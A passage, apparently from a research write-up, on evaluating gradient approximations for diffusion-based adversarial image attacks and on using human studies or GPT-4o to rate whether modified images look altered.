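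The cosine measurements would help explain the result. If the skip gradient has a low cosine with the exact gradient but succeeds as often, the classifier is probably so easy to fool that the direction hardly matters. If the cosine is high at first and falls as the noise changes, an attacker could use the skip gradient for early iterations and the exact gradient for the remaining images. If the exact gradient does worse despite a tuned step size, the next step is to check whether the loss rises as the gradient predicts. If it rises only for very small steps, that would suggest the chain amplifies changes too strongly for its gradient to be useful.

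A human study could then test the methods that do best. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of their study at about £215 per attack. They also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, for under $5. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% of DiffAttack's images but only 29% of AdvPP's, even though people rated AdvPP's images as modified on average. It could therefore screen out obvious failures, but a good rating from it wouldn't show that an image would fool people.
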